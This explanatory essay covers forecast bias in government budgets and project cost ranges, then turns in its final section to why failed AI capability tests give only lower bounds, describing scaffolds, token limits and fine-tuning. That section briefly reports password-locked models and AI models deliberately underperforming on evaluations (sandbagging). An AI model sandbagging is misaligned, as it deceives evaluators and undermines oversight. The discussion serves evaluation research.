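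### Optimistic governments and cautious ones

Governments in many other countries have been too optimistic in their forecasts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated both growth and the budget balance, and did so by more when forecasting three years ahead than one. They were also more optimistic during booms, which they tended to assume would last.

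Euro-area governments, which had to obey European deficit limits, were even more optimistic. A finance minister whose plan must meet a limit can cut spending or forecast faster growth, and forecasting faster growth is much less painful. Chile avoided the problem by having independent experts estimate the country's normal level of output and the long-run price of copper, its main export.

In a recent American example that fits the same incentive, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published projections far more favorable than CBO's before Congress passed a large tax and spending law in 2025. *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, finds that GDP and revenue have since fallen well short of the projections, while deficits have been much larger. One set of projections can't establish a bias, though,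 and CBO found that the administration's budget-year errors over the longer run were about the same size as its own.

The International Monetary Fund has found that governments' debts also tend to end up higher than forecast. Its *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2024 estimates *debt-at-risk*, which is how high debt could plausibly go if things went badly. The IMF's economists estimate the distribution of possible debt ratios three years ahead and report a point far into the upper tail. They estimated that world public debt could reach 115% of GDP in 2026, almost 20 percentage points above the central forecast. The distribution is skewed upward, so the bad outcomes lie further from the center than the good ones.

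Debt-at-risk is a one-sided report, like "at most 140" for the example project, but the economists had to estimate both sides of the distribution to produce it. They emphasize the upper tail because only high debt is dangerous. The method doesn't rule out debt below the forecast.

Canada's government deliberately reversed the usual direction of error. After large deficits and repeated missed targets, the finance ministry began in the mid-1990s to base its budgets on cautious economic assumptions and to add a contingency reserve. For years afterward, the budget balance was usually better than forecast. Christoffersen and Diebold's theory predicts this bias, because a finance minister who had promised to eliminate the deficit had much more to lose from a shortfall than from an unexpected surplus.

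Because the forecasts were cautious, Parliament debated each budget without knowing how much money would be available. Much of the unexpected surplus went to paying down debt. Some Canadians thought this was an excellent use of the money, while others thought they should have been able to vote on it. Adjusting Canada's forecasts in those years for the average optimism Frankel found would have moved them in the wrong direction.

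### Where the direction is stable enough to use

Neither the American nor the British record supports a fixed correction to forecasts of next year's total deficit. CBO's average error is too small to justify one, and its recent errors have had the opposite sign. The OBR's near-term forecasts tended to be too pessimistic, but a later one was too optimistic by £65 billion.

The case for one-sided intervals looks stronger for individual parts of a budget. CBO overestimated outlays in about three-quarters of the years between 1993 and 2024. If that means 24 out of 32, the p-value is 0.007. CBO's evaluation of its projections going back to 1984 also found a tendency to overestimate. Yet CBO underestimated outlays by 5% in 2022, 6% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, so its best-established bias did not hold in at least three of the four years from 2022 to 2025. Lowering its outlay projections based on the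 older record would have made them less accurate in those three years.

A correction is safer when the forecaster knows why the error recurs and the cause remains. The OBR found that it consistently underestimated receipts from insurance premium tax, and is reviewing how it forecasts them. The assumption that fuel duty will rise also causes a recurring error. Both errors are small, but a forecaster can correct them without guessing what the economy will do.

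The largest usable bias is in forecasts several years ahead that assume unchanged policy. American legislators have repeatedly cut taxes and raised spending, and CBO can't correct for this in its forecasts because it isn't allowed to predict new laws. For governments that make their own forecasts, the incentive Frankel describes is also likely to persist as long as the same people set the targets and the assumptions.

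As with project costs, the right response is to move the range and keep both ends. Suppose CBO projects a deficit of 6% of GDP for the sixth year, and an investor expects new laws to add 1 percentage point. Using CBO's two-thirds range of 1.9 points on either side, the investor's range would run from 5.1% to 8.9%. It should be wider, because nobody knows what Congress will do. But the lower end is below the original 6% projection, and deficits that small remain plausible, because an administration might raise tariffs again, as it did in 2025, or the economy might grow faster than expected.

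## Setting a cost range or a budget from past errors

An agency that has kept its old estimates can use the errors in them to set a range for its next project. The best-known method is *reference class forecasting*, in which the forecaster sets aside most details of the new project and looks at what happened to similar ones. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called this approach the *outside view*.

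Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

### From ten past projects to a range

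Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable finished projects, works out the distribution of their errors, and then places the new project in that distribution.

Suppose an agency has finished ten comparable projects. The ratios of their actual to estimated costs, from lowest to highest, are 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.45, 1.80 and 2.60. The agency estimates that a new project will cost 100. Multiplying this estimate by each ratio gives ten possible costs. An *uplift* is the percentage the agency adds to the estimate to reach a chosen figure.

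| Figure | How to find it | Cost | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | lowest ratio | 90 | −10% |
| P50 | halfway between the fifth and sixth | 115 | 15% |
| Mean | sum of 13.35, divided by ten | 133.5 | 33.5% |
| P80 | eighth ratio | 145 | 45% |
| P90 | ninth ratio | 180 | 80% |

The two-sided 80% range runs from 90 to 180, mostly above the original estimate. It is skewed, extending 25 below the median and 65 above. The lower end still matters because three of the ten projects cost no more than their estimates. A treasurer who only needs a ceiling can use the same ten numbers to set one at 145.

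With so few projects, these percentages are slightly too optimistic. If the new project is comparable, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. Three of those places are above the eighth past ratio, so the chance that the project costs more than 145 is 3/11, or 27%, rather than 20%. An agency that wants at least an 80% chance of staying within budget would have to set aside 180. With a hundred past projects, the correction is less than one percentage point.

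The mean is also sensitive to outliers. Dropping the project that cost 2.6 times its estimate would cut the mean uplift from 33.5% to 19%, while the P80 uplift would stay at 45%.

Forecasters can use this method for small jobs too. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen describes an experiment in which 19 teams at one software company estimated the same project. Some gave 90% ranges in their usual way, while others first wrote down how far off their estimates for similar projects had been. The second group's ranges were much more realistic, especially at the lower end. Two field experiments confirmed the improvement. So past errors can help a forecaster set the favorable side of a range as well as the unfavorable one.

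### Which percentile to fund

How much money the agency should set aside depends not only on the range but also on how bad a shortage would be compared with a surplus. A shortage might force the agency to stop work or renegotiate contracts, while a surplus ties up money that could have paid for something else.

Let s be the cost of being short by one million and r the cost of having one million left over. Let F(b) be the probability that the project costs no more than the budget b. Adding one more million to the budget saves s if the project turns out to need it, which has probability 1 − F(b), and wastes r otherwise. The agency should keep adding money until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

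s × (1 − F(b)) = r × F(b)

Rearranging gives

F(b) = s/(s + r)

If a shortage is four times as costly as a surplus, F(b) is 4/5, so the agency should fund the project at P80. For the ten past ratios, with s = 4 and r = 1, the average penalties are:

| Budget | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 (original estimate) | 141.5 |
| 115 (P50) | 111.5 |
| 133.5 (mean) | 92.3 |
| 145 (P80) | 86.5 |
| 180 (P90) | 86.5 |
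| 260 (highest) | 126.5 |

Every budget from 145 to 180 does equally well, because no past project fell between those two figures. Of these, 145 sets aside the least money. Budgeting for the worst case does worse than budgeting for the mean, even though a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus.

By the same rule, the percentile at which an agency funds a project implies how bad it considers a shortage relative to a surplus of the same size. Funding at P50 implies that the two are equally bad, funding at P70 that a shortage is 2.3 times as bad, and funding at P85 that it is 5.7 times as bad. These ratios assume that every extra million of shortage does the same harm. If a very large overrun would bankrupt a city, the city needs to fund at a higher percentile or buy insurance.

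### Scoring the forecaster

The same trade-off gives a way to score a forecaster who states a single percentile. If the forecaster states q as the p-th percentile (p = 0.8 for P80) and the project costs y, the *quantile loss* is

p × (y − q) if the cost is above q

(1 − p) × (q − y) if the cost is below q

If the forecast P80 is 145, a project that costs 130 gives a loss of 0.2 × 15 = 3, and one that costs 180 gives a loss of 0.8 × 35 = 28. Over many projects, a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by stating the true P80.

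Winkler's penalty for a two-sided interval, now usually called the *interval score*, combines two quantile losses. For an interval from l to u with a promised chance m of a miss, it is

(u − l) + (2/m) × (distance by which the cost misses the interval)

This equals 2/m times the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends. If the 80% range is 90 to 180 and the project costs 200, the losses are 0.1 × 110 = 11 for the P10 and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for the P90. Since m is 0.2, 2/m is 10. Ten times the sum of the losses is 290, which equals the width of 90 plus ten times the miss of 20.

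An interval with an open end has infinite width, so its interval score is always infinite. A careful "at least 90" would score the same as a careless "at least 10". For "at most 145", an analyst could use zero as the lower end, since costs can't be negative, but the score would then favor the wrong ceiling. Raising the ceiling by one adds one to the width and lowers the expected penalty by ten times the chance that the cost exceeds the ceiling. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the P90, which has a 10% chance of being too low, even though the agency asked for a P80. A one-sided forecast needs to be scored with the quantile loss for the end it states.

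*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) recommends matching the measure to the type of estimate in this way. It also recommends checking whether the ranges are informative, meaning wider for riskier projects. In 69 large Norwegian government projects, the P50 estimates were unbiased and the ranges had reasonably good coverage, but their widths didn't help identify the riskier projects. Such ranges are good enough for setting an overall budget but can't show which projects need closer attention.

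### Uplifts, frames and fans

Britain was the first country to require reference class forecasting. In 2003, the Treasury told officials to correct their estimates for optimism using data from past projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi then calculated uplifts for the Department for Transport, to apply at the decision to build:

| Type | Past projects | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
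| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts and got a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. On the rail curve, a 25% allowance gave the line less than a 50% chance of staying within budget. Arup thought its own figures were probably too low as well, because the uplifts were designed for projects at a later stage.

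A later update dealt with that problem. It added data from more than 6,500 British and foreign projects and gave separate rates for each main stage of approval, according to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.

An uplift is valid only for the kind of estimate it was derived from. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that its rail figures compare final costs with estimates that exclude contingency. If planners estimate 100, add a contingency of 15 and end up spending 120, the recorded optimism bias is 20%, although the project exceeded its budget by only about 4%. Adding a 20% uplift to an estimate that already includes contingency would count the same risk twice.

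Norway uses two percentiles to budget each project. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the system, which began in 2000 for projects above 500 million kroner. Independent consultants examine the agency's estimate and produce their own cost distribution. Parliament then approves a *cost frame* slightly below the P85, because managers have a list of simplifications they could make if money ran short. The agency must stay within a lower *steering frame*, usually the P50, unless the ministry agrees to let it go higher.

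NASA typically budgets at a 70% confidence level, according to Prince's *Being Certain about Uncertainty, Part 1*. For its larger projects, this is a *joint* confidence level, the probability of meeting both the budget and the deadline. If cost and schedule were independent, each would need a confidence level of about 84% for the joint level to be 70%. Because late projects usually cost more, the individual levels can be lower in practice.

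Prince, who managed a NASA cost office, compared the 70% confidence target with the record of 158 past projects. Costs did not grow in 24 of them and more than doubled in 19. Meeting the target would have required adding about 50% to the original estimates. Prince also warns that analysts' simulations can greatly understate uncertainty. On one major project in NASA's Constellation program to return astronauts to the Moon, the estimated cost almost doubled in less than three years. The simulated range also widened, whereas according to GAO guidance, ranges should narrow as a program matures.

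When a forecast covers several years, economists often draw the range as a *fan chart*, in which shaded bands spread out from the latest known figure. The Bank of England began publishing one for inflation in 1996. To make a fan lopsided, a forecaster can join two halves of different normal distributions at the most likely value, with standard deviation σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it. The probability of an outcome above the most likely value is then

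σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂)

and the mean exceeds the most likely value by about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁). Suppose the most likely deficit is 3% of GDP, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2. The deficit has a two-thirds chance of exceeding 3%, its mean is 3.8%, and its 80% range runs from 2.0% to 5.9%. The IMF's debt-at-risk is a single point near the upper edge of a fan like this.

### Did overruns fall?

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003. On average, they cost 5% more than their P50 budgets, which are meant to have a 50% chance of being enough. An earlier review of 50 projects for the Treasury found an average overrun of 38%. Of Park's 39 projects, 62% stayed within budget. If the true chance were 50%, a result at least this far from half would occur about one time in five, so the budgets were roughly as reliable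 as intended.

The fall from 38% to 5% overstates the improvement, because the earlier review covered large public procurement in general and 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Measured from a budget that already includes the standard 15% uplift, the 20.4% average overrun for roads in the 2002 study would be

1.204/1.15 − 1 = 4.7%

Park's 35 roads overran by 4.7% on average. The exact match is partly luck, since that average has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points and some projects may have used a different uplift. But the match suggests that the uplift corrected the budgets without improving the underlying estimates. Costs were still hard to predict, because the errors had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and the worst project overran by 176%.

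Park also looked at 68 American transport projects with P70 budgets based on simulations instead of past errors. Of these, 53% stayed within budget, significantly fewer than the intended 70%. This supports using past errors, although the two countries also differ in ways other than their forecasting methods.

In Norway, Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. The average error relative to the cost frame went from +13% to −11%, and the share of projects that overran fell from 72% to 27%. Errors on small projects, which the reform did not cover, hardly changed, so a general improvement in road building probably doesn't explain the change. Larger cost frames probably explain some of it.

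A P85 should be well above the average cost, so authorities that set P85s correctly will overestimate on average. Odeck and colleagues treated the road authorities' systematic overestimation as inaccuracy and concluded that the estimates had become no more accurate. If errors are normally distributed with the standard deviation of 17 points found after the reform, a correct P85 would produce an average error of about −18% and overruns on 15% of projects. The actual average error of −11% and overrun rate of 27% suggest that the frames were, if anything, too low. Odeck and colleagues also judged the consultants more accurate than the authorities because the consultants' average error was only −3%. If the consultants' figures were also P85s, that smaller error would make them worse estimates than the authorities'.

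Larger samples give similar results. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about 25% of 96 Norwegian projects exceeded their budgets. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) found that 41% cost less than their P50 estimates and that the average cost was 4.4% above the P50. Both the budgets and the P50 estimates therefore seem slightly too low, though the errors are small by international standards.

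The projects kept to their budgets more often than to their deadlines. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) covers 111 Norwegian projects, three in four of which cost less than budgeted. The 111 projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both targets. A project can therefore have a budget with a high chance of being sufficient but a low joint confidence level for cost and schedule.

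These results cover only cost changes after the final decision. Most of the growth had already occurred by then, as in Sweden. For Norwegian roads, Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found negligible average overruns during construction but increases of 30 to 50% during planning.

### Rankings and reference classes

Adding the same percentage uplift to every road's estimated cost doesn't change how the roads rank by benefit-cost ratio. If all their costs rise by 15%, all their ratios fall by the same proportion. Uplifts can change the ranking only between projects of different classes. Suppose a railway and a road are each estimated to cost 100, with benefits of 170 for the railway and 150 for the road. The railway has the higher ratio at first, 1.7 against 1.5, but the P50 uplifts reduce the ratios to 1.21 and 1.30, which puts the road ahead.

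Eliasson considers this a serious limitation, because a few projects account for most of the cost growth. Suppose the agency had applied the mean uplift of 33.5% to all ten past projects, each with an estimated cost of 100 and benefits of 140. All ten would have looked worthwhile, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.05, although three would end up costing more than 140. An uplift high enough to rule out those three would also have ruled out the seven good ones.

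A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found this trade-off. According to *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, uplifts would have prevented some loss-making dams but also blocked some profitable ones, and the economic performance of the whole group would not have improved.

An uplift can correct the budget of a project the government has already chosen, and can help reject projects that look barely worthwhile. To choose better among similar projects, the government needs information about each one, such as a ground survey, and must still be willing to cancel a project if that information is unfavorable.

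Choosing a reference class is also difficult. A class of all transport projects would be large but too varied to help much in planning a particular tunnel. A class of undersea rail tunnels in soft ground would be closer but might contain only three projects. Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues review favor the method over conventional estimates. Exceptions include Icelandic roads, where existing forecasts were already good, and a Danish megaproject, where the method brought no improvement. One comparison found that the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

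Promoters can also defeat the uplift by lowering their estimates. If they know that officials will add 40%, they can submit an estimate of 71 for a railway they expect to cost 100. Updating the reference class would eventually raise the uplift, but that would punish honest promoters too. In correspondence with Park, Kahneman argued that the method can still work against deliberate underestimates as long as an independent body checks the estimates. Flyvbjerg is less hopeful where politics is the main cause of the underestimates.

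### Budgets that get spent

A generous budget can also make a project more expensive. Managers who have 145 available may see little reason to finish for 100. In the extreme case where managers always spend at least their budget, P80 budgets would raise the average cost of the ten example projects from 133.5 to 160. The next reference class would then include these higher costs, so the P50 uplift would rise from 15% to 45%, making the larger budgets look necessary.

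Norway's two frames address this problem. If the managers in the example received only the P50 of 115, and the ministry released more only when a project needed it, the average would rise to 141 even if managers never spent less than 115. About three quarters of Norwegian projects cost less than their approved budgets, which contradicts the extreme version of the objection, that managers always spend everything available. Some padding may remain, because a project that finishes under budget might still have cost less with a smaller budget.

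### How people read a cost range

A sound range can still mislead its readers. In *Entirely possible overruns*, Teigen, Andersen and colleagues (2019) showed students, judges and construction company employees a graph of the probability distribution for a highway's cost. The participants still gave probabilities that did not add up correctly. They also rated an estimate as much less accurate if the cost landed just above rather than just below the stated maximum, even though that maximum was arbitrary.

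This mistake is especially likely with one-sided budgets. A cost of 146 would seem to refute "at most 145" and a cost of 144 to confirm it, although neither is surprising if 145 is a P80. A two-sided range also has a sharp cutoff at its upper end, but it at least shows that 145 is not the expected cost.

Adding words to the numbers may not help. Teigen and colleagues found that participants regularly used phrases such as "entirely possible" for unlikely costs near the top of the distribution. A minister who hears that a cost of 180 is entirely possible might take 180 as the forecast. It would be clearer to say that about one project in ten costs more than 180.

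Estimators can be just as unclear about what their estimates mean. Jørgensen asked software professionals what they had meant by estimates they had just given. Only 5% said the median, while 37% said the effort needed if almost nothing went wrong. An agency can use past errors to correct such estimates as long as the estimators keep meaning the same thing. If one of them starts giving P80s and the agency still adds an uplift, past errors no longer give the right correction.

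### One reserve for many projects

Suppose a government has 25 projects with independent, normally distributed costs, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The P80 of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, so funding each project at its P80 requires a reserve of about 25 above its expected cost, or 631 in total.

But it is very unlikely that all 25 will need their reserves at once. For independent projects, the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

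30 × √25 = 150

The P80 of the total is therefore 0.84 × 150, or about 126, above the expected total of 2,500. If the government can move money between projects, a shared reserve of 126 gives the same 80% chance of covering the total. Separate reserves totalling 631 would cover it in all but about one case in 80,000.

Pooling saves less when overruns occur together, for example because steel prices rise or because the same office made all the estimates. If every pair of projects has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes

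30 × √(25 × (1 + 24ρ))

| Correlation between projects | Shared reserve for P80 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 233 |
| 0.3 | 361 |
| 0.5 | 455 |
| 1 | 631 |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the reserve. Correlation can also increase the reserve needed within a single project. Jørgensen simulates a software job in which testing, administration and other supporting work grow in proportion to the programming. The P85 rises from 282 hours when the parts are treated as independent to 345 hours when the dependence is included.

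A shared reserve is harder to set when costs are skewed. Flyvbjerg, like Linesight, recommends P50 budgets for an investor with many projects. With the ten past ratios, 25 independent projects estimated at 100 each would get a total of 2,875 at P50. Their expected total cost is about 3,338, and the budget would be enough only about 2% of the time. The P80 of the total is roughly 3,540. Funding each project at its own P80 would take 3,625, only slightly more, and would give the government about an 87% chance of having enough. With such skewed costs, P80 budgets for individual projects over-reserve much less than the example with normally distributed costs suggests, because projects with large overruns use up most of what the others leave over.

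## Why a failed test sets only a lower bound on what an AI model can do

An agency eventually learns what a project cost and can use the error in its forecast to correct the next one. People who test an AI model may never learn the most it can do. A failure may be due to poor elicitation, and nobody can try every other method, so the best performance testers see may fall short of the best possible.

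### Capability as a maximum

A model's success rate depends on its *set-up*, meaning the prompt, tools, number of attempts and any further training. Let p(e) be the model's true success rate on some kind of task with set-up e, meaning the rate it would average over endless repetitions. Let E(B) be all the set-ups that somebody could build within a budget B of money, computing power and skilled work. The model's capability at that budget is

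C(B) = the highest p(e) among all set-ups e in E(B)

Suppose the budget allows three set-ups, with true success rates of 20%, 35% and 50%. The model's capability is the highest of these, 50%. If the evaluators try only the first two, the elicitation gap is the difference between 50% and 35%, or 15 percentage points. Trying more set-ups can shrink the gap but can't make it negative, because the best set-up tried can't be better than the best one the budget allows. Capability can rise but can't fall as the budget grows, so the claim "the model can't do this" is incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

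Sampling error is a separate problem, and it can raise or lower the score. On a test of 100 questions, the 35% set-up might easily score 30% or 40%. Using more questions would reduce that error but would leave the elicitation gap at 15 points. If the set-up scores exactly 35%, the evaluators can be 95% confident that its true rate, and therefore the model's capability, is at least 27%. So the lower bound that a test supports is somewhat below the score.

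*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. Completing a task shows conclusively that a model can do it, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its abilities as well as possible. In the paper's main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

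Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Their conclusion is most convincing when the budget for eliciting those capabilities is unlimited. They acknowledge that if the worry is misuse, evaluators only need to consider what people could elicit. B can then be the budget of the most capable likely attacker, and evaluators can sometimes argue for an upper limit at that budget.

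### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts a task 50 times with one set-up and fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^50. That chance equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The evaluators can therefore state a 95% upper limit of about 6%, but only for the set-up they used. Even if the team that first tested GPT-4 Turbo had repeated its test thousands of times and measured the 5% precisely, its result would still have been 66 points below what another set-up achieved.

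Even for the tested set-up, a limit of 6% may not be reassuring. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Under the definition above, "try 100 times and keep any success" counts as a set-up, with a 99% success rate. It only helps someone who can recognize a success and tolerate the failures. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses can't tell which is right.

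The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 5% chance of success. An average of 5% over many tasks could instead mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case 100 attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. Evaluators can tell the difference only by repeating each task, and a few repetitions aren't enough, because five failures in five attempts give a 95% upper limit of 45% on the success rate.

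### Different software around the same model

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools and controls what happens after each of its actions. Evaluators can measure part of the elicitation gap by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and the tasks fixed.

One of the largest recent gaps comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the test's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The earlier Opus 4.1 had scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. The team that runs the test isn't sure why the result reversed. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's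 detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced models, found no gain from AI companies' own coding tools on its software tasks (METR 2026). When it resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple general-purpose scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent tool, in only 14.5%. METR suggests that this isn't surprising, because companies designed these tools for a person who checks in on the work, whereas its tests leave the model alone.

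Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants, with three attempts at each question. The largest difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so how the scaffolds organized the work may not explain the whole difference.

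GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Much of that could be chance, because noise alone would usually produce a gap between the highest and lowest of three scores. With 258 attempts per scaffold on the harder questions, that gap could average about 5 points even if the three scaffolds were equally good.

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. That finding and the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 make it risky to measure the gap for one model and add it to the next model's score.

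### More tokens and more attempts

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much higher token limits than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct.

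| Test | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |

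The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise, since the researchers used only 12 of its problems, each worth about 8 points.

As with cost overruns, the size of the gap depends on the baseline. The higher limit made almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro because the usual limit was already generous. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, a higher limit didn't help because all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

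The gains from repeated answers are harder to interpret, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they were not. The 25.2-point gain is real for someone who can check the answers, but a user who has to accept the model's first or last answer would see a smaller one. On HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

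AISI has found especially large gaps in tests of hacking ability. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given probability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14. A low limit affects long tasks most, because the model runs out of tokens before it can finish them.

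Longer runs are affordable, too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, and runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. An attacker could therefore make 100 attempts at a task for about $1,000. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so later gains cost more. In a separate study of attacks on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit.

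AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. A score that has stopped rising is also a lower bound, because it may have reached the limit of that scaffold rather than the limit of the model. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about the tests on which extra tokens brought little improvement.

### Further training and hidden abilities

Evaluators who can change the model itself can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. But if the score rises afterward, it isn't obvious whether the training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one.

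*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers a way to distinguish abilities a model lacks from abilities it has but doesn't show. Its experiments adjusted only a few randomly chosen *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that training changes. Adjusting 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 200 bytes, about two or three sentences of text. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics or programming, so the model must already have had most of the recovered ability. *Bits That Count* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much a model learns during training. When the ability already exists, a single example can sometimes bring out much of the model's maximum performance.

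These results matter when the definition of capability includes a budget. Full fine-tuning may require data and computing power that few people have, but almost anyone who can train the model could unlock an ability that takes only one example.

Evaluators normally don't know a model's true capability, so they can't tell how much of it their methods have missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. *Password-locked* models, for instance, show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. An experimenter can measure how well the model performs with the password, then check whether an elicitation method reaches the same level without it.

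*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower subject. Rewarding good answers often worked without demonstrations, but less reliably. Fine-tuning therefore works best for tasks that people already know how to do well. A model may also underperform deliberately, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that such a model's abilities may be harder to elicit than those of a password-locked one.

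### What academic papers test and report

A lower bound is useful only if readers know which model and set-up produced it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

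The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyze gave a date. For the others, the audit generally assumed testing 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that give a date may use better models, or the assumed dates may be too late for the rest. In both groups, the typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one.

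The papers also leave out much of the test set-up. Many newer models have a *reasoning mode*, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and using it can greatly affect the score. Only 21.2% of the papers that tested such models reported whether the mode was on. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

A success in one of these papers is much more informative than a failure. If an old model can do something and people can still use that model, then AI can do it. The newest model can usually do it too, though AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. But "AI fails at diagnosis" might mean that an outdated model failed once, without tools or reasoning, so we can't treat it as even a rough estimate of what the best models can do.

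### When a score overstates ability

The lower-bound argument assumes that every success shows the ability the test is meant to measure, but a model can also pass because it has already seen the answer. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every advanced model it checked could reproduce details of some of the problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. If leaked knowledge explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score.

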